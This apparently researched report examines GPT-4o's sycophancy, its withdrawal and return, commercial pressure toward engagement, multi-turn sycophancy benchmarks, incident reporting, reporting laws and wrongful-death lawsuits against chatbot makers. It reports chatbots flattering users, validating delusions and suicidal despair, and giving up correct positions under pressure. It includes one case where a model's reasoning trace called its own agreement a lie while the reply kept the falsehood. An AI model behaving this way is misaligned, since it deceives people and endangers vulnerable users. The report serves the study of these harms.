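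GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for 101 days after the rollback began. On August 7, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, an organization that reviews media and technology for families, worked with psychiatrists at a Stanford University lab to compare the two models. Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. But it could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though still poorly when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

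These comparisons suggest that GPT-5 did correct the problem, and more substantially than the rollback had. But the correction took much longer, with GPT-5 released about five months after the March emails.

### How GPT-4o came back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it introduced GPT-5. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no transition period and that users who reopened an old GPT-4o conversation were switched to GPT-5. One purpose of the removal was to spare users from choosing among a confusing list of models, so although it had the effect of a safety correction, safety may not have been the main reason for it.

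Users protested within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users had built their work around the older models. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that the company was also losing subscribers.

By noon in California on August 8, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He added that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to support it. By August 12, every paying user could select the model again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* quotes Altman as admitting that the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities. Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that Altman also called the GPT-5 launch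 botched.

OpenAI took about a day to promise users the return of GPT-4o, which they missed, but it had taken more than three months after the rollback to replace it with a safer model. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because restoring an existing model is much faster than training and testing a new one. Still, the protest brought a quick decision, while the people GPT-4o was harming had no comparable way to press for its removal.

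OpenAI then tried to keep the model available while limiting the danger. In September 2025, even if a user had selected GPT-4o, it began switching some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI announced the plan on September 2 and that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on September 27 that the switch could happen mid-conversation. This was more targeted than removing GPT-4o, since someone could still use it for fiction but might get a different model when discussing suicide.

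Many GPT-4o users disliked this compromise too. The Wall Street Journal reports that questions about the model dominated a public question-and-answer session with Altman in late October, and many came from people worried about the new safeguards. Altman said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm they did not want. He promised to keep it available to paying adults, at least for now.

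### Approval as pressure on the developer

Approval can shape a company much as it shapes a model. People who like a chatbot's replies come back more often, and some subscribe. Employees see usage and revenue rise, so they have a reason to keep whatever caused the increase. If a safer version feels colder, some people use it less or cancel, and employees have a reason to make it warmer again. This can happen even if the developer never trains on thumbs-up ratings.

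There is evidence for each part of this process at OpenAI. By April 2025, the team that ran ChatGPT had come to treat the rate at which people returned daily or weekly as an important measure. People involved in training GPT-4o told The Wall Street Journal that employees credited the model with large jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. Wu cites estimates by the data company Appfigures that ChatGPT's mobile revenue rose by 22% on the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o and reached $20.3 million that month, a record at the time. This jump in revenue came before the flattery of the 2025 updates, and new features such as voice may account for much of it. But it helps explain why the company would be reluctant to lose the model's users.

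In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. He wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That month, Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

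In December, Altman declared a "code red" as OpenAI tried to hold off Google. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that he was putting ChatGPT's popularity ahead of more ambitious research. According to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, they also reported that he wanted to make "better use of user signals". Futurism took this to mean that OpenAI would accept more sycophancy in exchange for engagement. That goes beyond the quoted words, because user signals can include complaints and signs of regret. But a company under orders to grow quickly will be tempted to use the signals that arrive first.

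OpenAI replies that it aims for "healthy engagement". It treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, which is reasonable for tasks such as debugging a program but less convincing for emotional conversations. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may not have caused these outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Either way, frequent return visits are poor evidence that people are doing well.

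Experiments suggest that a company competing for users would face this pressure even without an order from its chief executive. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than less sycophantic ones, both when judging hypothetical situations and when talking with a model themselves. If one developer makes its chatbot more candid and its competitors don't, some users may conclude that the candid one is worse.

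Harm to users produces a much weaker commercial signal than their dislike of a model's tone. Someone who cancels after losing their savings on a bad plan costs OpenAI the same $20 or more a month as someone who cancels because GPT-5 seems cold, and may do so months later without explanation. Usage figures therefore give more weight to whichever group is larger and leaves sooner, however badly each person is affected. A lawsuit or a penalty could make harm more expensive for OpenAI.

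User feedback can help bring about a correction, as it did in April 2025, when many people found GPT-4o's flattery annoying and told OpenAI so. Correction is harder when people like the behavior that harms them, or when the people who like it far outnumber those it harms. Medicine deals with a similar problem by letting an outside licensing board take away a doctor's license. Loyal patients can write to the board, but it doesn't lose their fees if it decides against the doctor, whereas OpenAI loses some income when it removes a popular model.

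### Whether users were wrong to want it back

Some people who defended GPT-4o may have valued it for more than flattery. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. If his account is accurate, he had good reasons for his attachment. People also become attached to friends, teachers and therapists who help them.

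Some users had more ordinary reasons for objecting to the loss of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o from August 6 to 14, 2025. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some did both. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. In many posts, users objected that OpenAI had taken away a choice they were paying for, and Lai concludes that this helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. The analysis shows an association rather than a cause, and the posts came from only 381 accounts.

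Drawing on 61,846 posts published between August 2025 and March 2026, Wu argues more broadly that people develop habits and expectations around a particular model, so a newer one with better test scores may still be a poor replacement for them. Wu says developers should consider this loss when they retire a model and should treat users' experience as evidence about its effects. Technical tests, for example, could easily miss the value of a writing partner whose style a novelist has learned to work with.

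Removing a model can also harm people who rely on it. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who had formed a relationship with a GPT-4o persona, feared that its withdrawal could lead some users to suicide. Willison reports that Casey Fiesler, a professor, raised a similar concern that people who depend on a chatbot for life advice could suffer if it suddenly stopped giving it. Platformer argued that developers should normally give users several months to move to another model, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

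These arguments support better notice and a gradual transition more strongly than they support keeping a harmful model indefinitely. We cannot tell from the posts whether GPT-4o did more good than harm, because people chose to use the hashtag #Keep4o, and someone the model had hurt would have little reason to do so. A person can also be sincerely grateful for advice that later turns out badly, as the café owner was in the first months of the lease.

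The attachment may partly be a result of the training. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a comparison of GPT generations, cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, we should discount their protests somewhat, as we would a patient's praise for a doctor who prescribes addictive drugs on request. But one could use the same reasoning to dismiss any preference for a product designed to be pleasant. The warning applies more strongly when users want behavior that endangers them, such as agreement with a delusion, than when they want a lively writing style.

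A developer can therefore try to keep what people like while removing what harms them. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm and offer more support for creative work. The approach is sensible, but warmth and sycophancy may be hard to separate. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 Nature article titled "Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy".

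### The retirement of GPT-4o

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. This gave users 15 days' notice, although Altman had promised plenty of notice the previous August. The company said that its newer models now had the improvements people had asked for and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure understates demand for GPT-4o, because only people who paid at least $20 a month could select the model, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new conversation. If one ChatGPT user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. The Wall Street Journal estimated that hundreds of thousands of people could still be using it. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against its retirement, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building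 DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were trying to recreate it themselves.

OpenAI's public explanation did not mention harm. But people briefed on the decision told The Wall Street Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings: the company found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harmful outcomes. Lawyers for the plaintiffs credited their lawsuits. All of these reasons may have contributed, and it is hard to say which was decisive. The decision was easier because few people still used the model, so OpenAI had far less to lose than in August.

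Some versions of GPT-4o also remained available after the retirement. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customized chatbots until April 3. Other companies could still build products on it through OpenAI's programming interface. Wu notes that OpenAI removed the later version from that interface on February 17, leaving one from November 2024 as the most recent available there. That version predates the troubled updates of 2025.

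GPT-4o was in ChatGPT for 641 days and was the default model for 451 of them. OpenAI retired it 290 days after completing the April rollback. In between, the company introduced a safer replacement, restored GPT-4o after users protested, and diverted some sensitive conversations away from it.

### Sycophancy in later models

Newer models still give way to users, often after a long argument. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models by having another AI model play a stubborn, mistaken user. Each conversation began with a question that contained a false factual assumption or a stereotype. The simulated user then made a new one-sentence argument in each reply, choosing from 24 tactics, for up to 25 turns. The researchers counted a collapse when the tested model asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

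| Model | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false facts include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not initially give the correct position. OpenAI's model was the most resistant of the four, which is consistent with an improvement since April 2025. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4o, so the results cannot show how much has changed. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own score. A human checked 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 88.

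The test measures whether a model gives in under pressure, which is different from volunteering praise for a bad business plan. Few users would argue about a fact for 25 turns, but they may well spend that long on a relationship or a grievance. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with a weaker position, and were followed by some weakening in 44.3% of the turns in which the simulated user tried them. *The Granularity Gap* similarly found that requests for personal validation produced an average sycophancy score of 3.27, compared with 1.72 for unethical proposals.

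Better knowledge may not solve the problem. Some models generate text, called a reasoning trace, while working toward an answer. Tang and colleagues found that the trace still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analyzed. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect vehicles by sensing metal, then agreed on the twelfth turn that they use weight sensors. Its trace described this agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply contained none. A trace may not fully explain why a model gave a particular answer, but in these cases the model could evidently still produce the correct one.

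*The Granularity Gap* found that sycophancy became less common across successive generations of Gemini models but did more damage to truthfulness when it occurred. The correlation used to measure this damage rose from 0.30 in Gemini 2.0 to 0.41 in Gemini 2.5 and 0.50 in Gemini 3.0. A developer that tracked only how often its model was sycophantic would have seen an improvement and missed the growing damage.

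A test can also miss a problem because it is too short. When the simulated user pressed a stereotype on GPT-5.6 Terra, the model never collapsed in the first five turns, but it collapsed within 25 turns in 20% of conversations. If OpenAI's promised tests for sycophancy stopped after five turns, they could miss such failures and leave users to find them. The company had reason to run longer tests, since it had acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

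## Incident reports: what reaches a developer and what is lost

OpenAI learned of GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend because users posted examples in public. When the harm from advice is private and appears months later, the developer usually learns of it only if somebody reports it. An incident report describes a particular harm or near miss, links it to a product, and reaches someone who can change that product. It might be a customer's email, a form that a doctor fills in, or a note from an employee who has read a troubling conversation.

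### From the harm to its cause

Suppose the café owner's report goes as well as it could. The owner notices the harm in September, when the savings are gone. In October, the owner rereads old conversations, connects the loss with the chatbot's advice, and writes to the developer. A support worker who mostly handles passwords and refunds recognizes that the message is about the model's behavior and forwards it to the people who train the model. They find the January conversation and work out why the model praised the plan.

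The report could have failed at any of these five steps. Some people never notice a harm, such as a user whose chatbot took their side in every quarrel and who thinks their divorce was overdue. Others notice the harm but don't suspect the chatbot, or suspect it but are too embarrassed to tell anyone. The support worker may treat the message as a refund request because the owner also asked for money back. By the time the right team reads it, the owner may have deleted the conversation. If four in five reports got through each step, about a third would get through all five ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). If half got through each step, about 3% would get through all five.

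To find the cause, the team needs the conversation, the version of the model that wrote the reply, the system prompt it had, and whatever the memory feature had added. A chatbot's wording is also partly random, so a single bad reply may be a fluke. The team can check by replaying the conversation up to that point, say 100 times on the January model and 100 times on the version before it. If the January model praises the plan 70 times and the older one 20 times, the update made flattery more likely. If both praise it 70 times, the cause is older than the update. If both praise it only once, the owner got a rare bad reply, and there may be little to fix.

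A replay cannot show whether the owner would have turned down the lease if the model had answered candidly. A court deciding on compensation would need to consider that, but a developer can correct the model without knowing it.

### Who might tell the developer

A thumbs-down is the easiest report to send, but people rarely go back to rate a reply they received months earlier. Users can describe everything that happened in a written complaint, but only if they are alive, blame the chatbot and take the time to write. Even a grateful message, like the emails Altman received in March 2025, can be a warning if someone recognizes the enthusiasm as a possible symptom.

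Even when nobody reports an incident, the developer's own logs contain what the user wrote and what the model replied, unless the user or the company has deleted them. But the logs usually don't show what happened after the conversation. A user who stops writing because they died or went into the hospital looks the same in the usage data as one who lost interest.

Clinicians often see what happened to a patient but not the advice the chatbot gave. A psychiatrist who admits a patient with mania can ask about chatbots, but may not get to read the conversations and probably won't know which version of the model was involved. Confidentiality also limits what the psychiatrist can pass on. The developer has the advice and the clinician or family knows what happened next, so someone has to put the two together.

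Journalists sometimes manage this by interviewing relatives and reading the conversations. Their stories also reach a company's executives without passing through its support desk. But editors prefer dramatic cases, so they rarely cover something like a failed café. Public databases of AI incidents have much the same bias when they rely on press coverage. A regulator can demand records that a company would rather keep private, but only if the regulator knows enough to ask for them.

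### What doctors leave unreported

For decades, medicine has had a system for reporting drug side effects. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Hazell and Shakir, covered 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study provided an estimate of what share of the side effects found through intensive data collection had never reached the official reporting system. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half lay between 82% and 98%.

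Reporting was better for serious reactions, but still poor. Across 19 studies that each examined one serious reaction to one drug, the median under-reporting rate was 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, in which the national monitoring program received reports of only 4%, or about 27. But a study at one Australian center found reports for 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions, so low reporting is not inevitable. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) notes that an earlier review had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

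Doctors reporting side effects have advantages that people reporting chatbot harms would lack. The prescription lists the drug and the dose, and another patient with the same prescription gets the same substance. Medical records seldom include what a chatbot said, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone falls ill. I would be surprised if people reported chatbot harms more completely than doctors report side effects, although we can't tell from the drug studies how large the difference is.

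Even when many cases go unreported, a single well-documented report may be enough to find a fault, since the developer can replay the conversation, and reports from many users can show a pattern. But the developer can't judge from these reports how common the harm is. Ten reports would represent about 170 cases if 94% went unreported, about 55 if 82% did, and 500 if 98% did.

### Messages that OpenAI already had

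Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers for her mother allege that she had expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times in the preceding 18 months. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never blocked or ended a conversation with her or flagged one for human review. If this is true, OpenAI had the warnings in its own records and did not need an outside report.

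By the lawyers' account, when Carrier asked ChatGPT in March 2024 how to deal with suicidal thoughts, it encouraged her to talk to someone she trusted, call a crisis line and consider therapy. The lawyers accept that its replies remained appropriate for the rest of that year. In the summer of 2025 it again suggested a crisis line. When Carrier objected that these services were useless, ChatGPT dropped the suggestion and told her that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". It gave her a crisis number in a later exchange, but also kept inviting her to continue talking to it. This was about two months after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

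The lawyers say OpenAI had software that scored every message for several kinds of risk and could act when a score passed a threshold. The software may have judged messages one at a time, which could explain the lack of review. A threshold low enough to flag every worrying sentence would also flag novelists, nurses and worried parents, so a company might set it high and miss someone who says something moderately alarming every two weeks. In May 2026, OpenAI said that recognizing risk that emerges over time is a difficult, long-term challenge because the signals can be spread across many messages.

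Good replies may also have hidden the problem. If a company grades each reply separately, a reply that recommends a crisis line passes, and so does the next one two weeks later. Somebody has to read the whole series to notice the failure, which is that the person is getting worse.

Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have connected Alice Carrier's death to a chatbot. The lawyers say her family had no idea how badly she was suffering. According to a press release by Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing her mother, Kristie Carrier found the conversations when she went through her daughter's devices after the death. She sued 344 days after Alice died. If Alice had deleted her conversations, her mother might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

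IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. The complaint reproduces only selected messages and also describes Carrier's borderline personality disorder and a painful conflict with her partner, so it cannot establish that different replies would have saved her. The claim about human review is much narrower, and OpenAI should be able to confirm or refute it from its own records.

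It is less obvious what OpenAI should have done with a flagged conversation. Carrier objected to crisis lines partly because they call the police. If users knew that ChatGPT might alert the police or their families, some would stop confiding in it, and it could no longer refer them to help or support them in other ways. But a developer could have a small team review conversations under strict privacy rules to correct the model, without contacting anyone about the user. Strangers would still be reading very intimate messages, and the review might come too late for the person who wrote them, but it could protect later users.

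### How many people show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates what percentage of users show signs of serious distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts the percentages into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week |
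|---|---:|---:|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

We can't add the rows together because some people show more than one sign, and we can't add the weeks together because many of the same people may appear in each. OpenAI warns that its software wrongly flags some conversations and that its estimates may change significantly as its methods improve.

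These numbers are part of the reason a company can't just have a person read every worrying conversation. Suppose that 1.2 million people a week are considering suicide, and that software finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag 960,000 people correctly and about 4 million wrongly, so about one flag in five would be right. If each reviewer could check 500 people a week, the company would need roughly 10,000 reviewers. It could shorten the list by selecting only people who had sent, for example, five such messages within three months, a threshold Carrier would have met at her average rate.

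The estimates do not show how many people ChatGPT harmed. People already in crisis may turn to a chatbot because it is available at any hour. If 0.15% of users would have shown signs of suicidal planning in a given week without ChatGPT, OpenAI's figure is consistent with the chatbot having no effect, or with it helping some people and harming an equal number. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need a comparison, such as randomly assigning similar users to two versions of the model and following them for months.

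The attachment figure is more closely tied to the product, since nobody can be attached to ChatGPT without using it. But a lonely person may become attached and be no worse off. The figure also doesn't show how many of the attached users had withdrawn from their friends before they started using ChatGPT.

OpenAI nevertheless used its logs to improve the model without waiting for complaints. It wrote guides describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, retrained the model and measured recent conversations again. It estimated that, compared with the August 15, 2025 version of GPT-5, replies falling short of the guides were 65% less common in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. More than 170 clinicians contributed, but those who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The result is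 encouraging, but OpenAI did not report whether the people who received the replies fared any better.

Detecting distress also doesn't necessarily produce an incident report. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a switch to a reasoning model when a user seems distressed, which may get the user a better answer immediately. But unless an employee later reads the earlier messages, nobody asks whether the original model had been making things worse.

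### Whether anyone must report a death

Suppose an adult dies by suicide after a chatbot has spent months validating their despair, and the developer learns of the death from a relative. In California, where OpenAI and many of its competitors are based, the obvious law to check is *SB 53* (2025), which deals with the most powerful AI models. It requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

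The death would almost certainly not qualify. The definition covers four kinds of incident:

- death or injury after somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them;
- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model;
- a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

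A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as an attack with a biological weapon. Even 51 separate suicides would not obviously count as a single incident. It is also hard to call a model uncontrolled when it validates users as it was trained to, though a lawyer might argue that a chatbot that encourages suicide is out of control. The 24-hour rule doesn't help, because it also applies only to critical safety incidents.

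The relative could report the death to the same office, since SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. But the office has to review only developers' reports and may choose whether to review those from the public. Individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without names, so an outside researcher could learn how many incidents it reviewed but perhaps not enough to study any of them.

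California's *SB 243* (2025) is closer to the case because it concerns companion chatbots and suicide. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company advertises it. A company might still dispute whether the law covers its chatbot, because an analysis for the California Legislature contrasted general-purpose models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions.

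From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and what protocols they have for handling suicidal thoughts. The law allows them to include nothing else, so the report would not mention the death. If the chatbot had given the person a crisis number six times, those six referrals would be counted alongside referrals for people who recovered. If it had validated the person's despair without ever recognizing it as suicidal, it would have added nothing to the total. A rising total could mean that more users were in danger, that the software had become better at detecting them, or that the company had gained users.

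The annual schedule is also slow. An operator would include a referral from January 2027 in its 2028 report, up to 18 months later if it reports in July. According to the California Senate, the bill's reports were meant to give "a more complete picture" of how chatbots affect mental health. An earlier version of the bill would have been more informative. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, it would have required operators to count how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject, and to have independent auditors check their platforms.

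California has since gone further for children. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which in certain cases requires an operator to notify parents if their child threatens self-harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 and whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

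*SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a version of the bill from before the final amendments that included something close to a real incident-reporting system. Anyone could have reported a child safety incident to the operator and read other people's reports, and the state's attorney general would have set up another public channel by 2028. The operator would have had 12 hours to warn a parent of a substantial risk if the child's account was linked to theirs. A parent who suspected a chatbot was harming their child could have looked for similar cases before dismissing the experience as a coincidence.

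The same version shows how privacy can conflict with learning from harm. The operator would have permanently deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent chose otherwise. This would protect children from having their secrets stored for years, but if a parent reported a harm a week later, the developer might have nothing to replay. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the signed law requires operators to turn off memory between conversations by default. Its protections are for children, so they would not have covered Carrier, who was 24, unless the operator chose to apply them to everyone instead of checking ages.

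New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, but like SB 53 it mainly covers catastrophes. The state's separate law on companion chatbots requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts but does not require operators to report a death. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to covering the case, because its definition of a serious incident includes the death of one person if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But a developer would first have to learn of the death and accept that its model may have contributed to it, and it has little incentive to accept that quickly.

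A regulator can also ask questions without waiting for a report. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. The commission used its power to study an industry, which does not require accusing anyone of breaking the law. An order like this could reveal how many conversations a company's software flagged and how many of those an employee read, but only if the regulator asked for both numbers.

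## Lawsuits over chatbot deaths as a source of information

A family that sues a chatbot company can force it to answer questions that no regulator has thought to ask. The risk of losing the lawsuit may also make the company more careful. Even if the company never pays anything, the information can show developers and the public how a conversation went wrong. Families have brought many of these cases against OpenAI and Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters.

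### What each stage of a lawsuit reveals

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiffs set out what they believe happened. The complaint may be the first document to describe both the chatbot conversation and its aftermath.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide on April 22, 2026. His family says in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) that he had used ChatGPT occasionally for nearly three years, for things like homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read the Roman philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The family alleges that over the next three months the chatbot steered him toward nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, despite being aware of his age. They say that on March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it did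 not alert them in the 23 days before he died.

If this account is accurate, OpenAI could look for other conversations in which a teenager started by asking about philosophy and slowly came to express despair. It could also write a test that starts with the question about Stoicism and continues over many sessions. A test that started with a suicidal message would skip the months when the family says the harm happened.

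But a complaint gives one side's account, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, Mathias's father says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The count doesn't show who kept using the words, and a student reading Aristotle might produce a similar one.

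Court papers can also contain mistakes. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) comes with a motion that the families' lawyers filed in November 2025. The motion gives two ages for one of the dead men, Joshua Enneking, and dates an earlier lawsuit to August 2026, nine months after the motion was filed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* describes the motion as a partisan presentation, as motions generally are.

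A company's legal response can include facts that the complaint left out. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. This makes the chatbot's responses seem less callous than selected quotations might. It also suggests a fault for OpenAI to investigate. A referral that a user has ignored 100 times is probably not working, and the software could have treated the repetition as a warning.

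In the next stage, discovery, each side must hand over documents and make witnesses available for questioning under oath. The families' lawyers estimated that preparing eight cases against OpenAI would require questioning at least 20 company personnel, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and retrieving terabytes of records. Those records might show how much weight OpenAI gave to thumbs-up ratings in April 2025, a detail its public account did not include. The company can also learn from discovery, for example if a lawyer asks an executive about a safety researcher's warning that had gone unread in a chat channel.

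The public may see little of this material, because courts often issue protective orders that restrict who can read it. In their motion, the lawyers said they expected complex protective orders.

Discovery can be fast when a judge sees an emergency. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge gave OpenAI until April 17, eight days after she sued, to provide her lawyers with his chat logs. But one person's chat logs are much easier to produce than years of records about how a company trained and tested a model.

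At trial, a judge or jury weighs the family's account against the company's and makes findings of fact. If the company asks a judge to dismiss the case before trial, the judge generally assumes that the complaint's allegations are true and decides whether the law would then allow the claim. A ruling for the family at this stage therefore does not confirm that the chatbot did what the complaint alleges.

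### The Setzer case and its settlement

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on February 28, 2024, after becoming deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. On October 22, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Her lawyers describe the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, as the first wrongful-death lawsuit against an AI company in the United States.

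In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed, as Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability* announced for Garcia's side. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. The company argued that the First Amendment covered the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. The court allowed the company to assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

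The ruling showed that other families could bring a case like this and that developers might have to defend one. It didn't establish that the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. A court is now unlikely to decide that, because court filings in January 2026 showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

A settlement ends the case without putting the family through a trial over their child's last messages, and it is hard to blame anyone for accepting that. But the company keeps whatever it learned while preparing its defense, and everyone else, including other developers and psychiatrists treating teenagers who use similar apps, has only what became public before the settlement. The parties could keep the amount private and still publish which safeguards failed, though the company would have little reason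 to agree unless the family insisted.

Garcia's lawyers did use some of what they learned in a later case. In a November 2025 motion, they say that Tech Justice Law, one of the organizations representing her, based the Raine lawsuit largely on the findings and claims in the Character.AI litigation. They are partisan, but well placed to know how they prepared their own case. Users would have been better off if OpenAI's safety staff had learned the same things first.

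### From Raine to 33 coordinated cases

The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of negligence, selling a defective product, and failing to warn users about it. It also names Sam Altman as a defendant. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious Adam Raine's conversations were but never ended them.

Seven more lawsuits followed on November 6, 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. In their motion, the lawyers say that all eight cases, including Raine, involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

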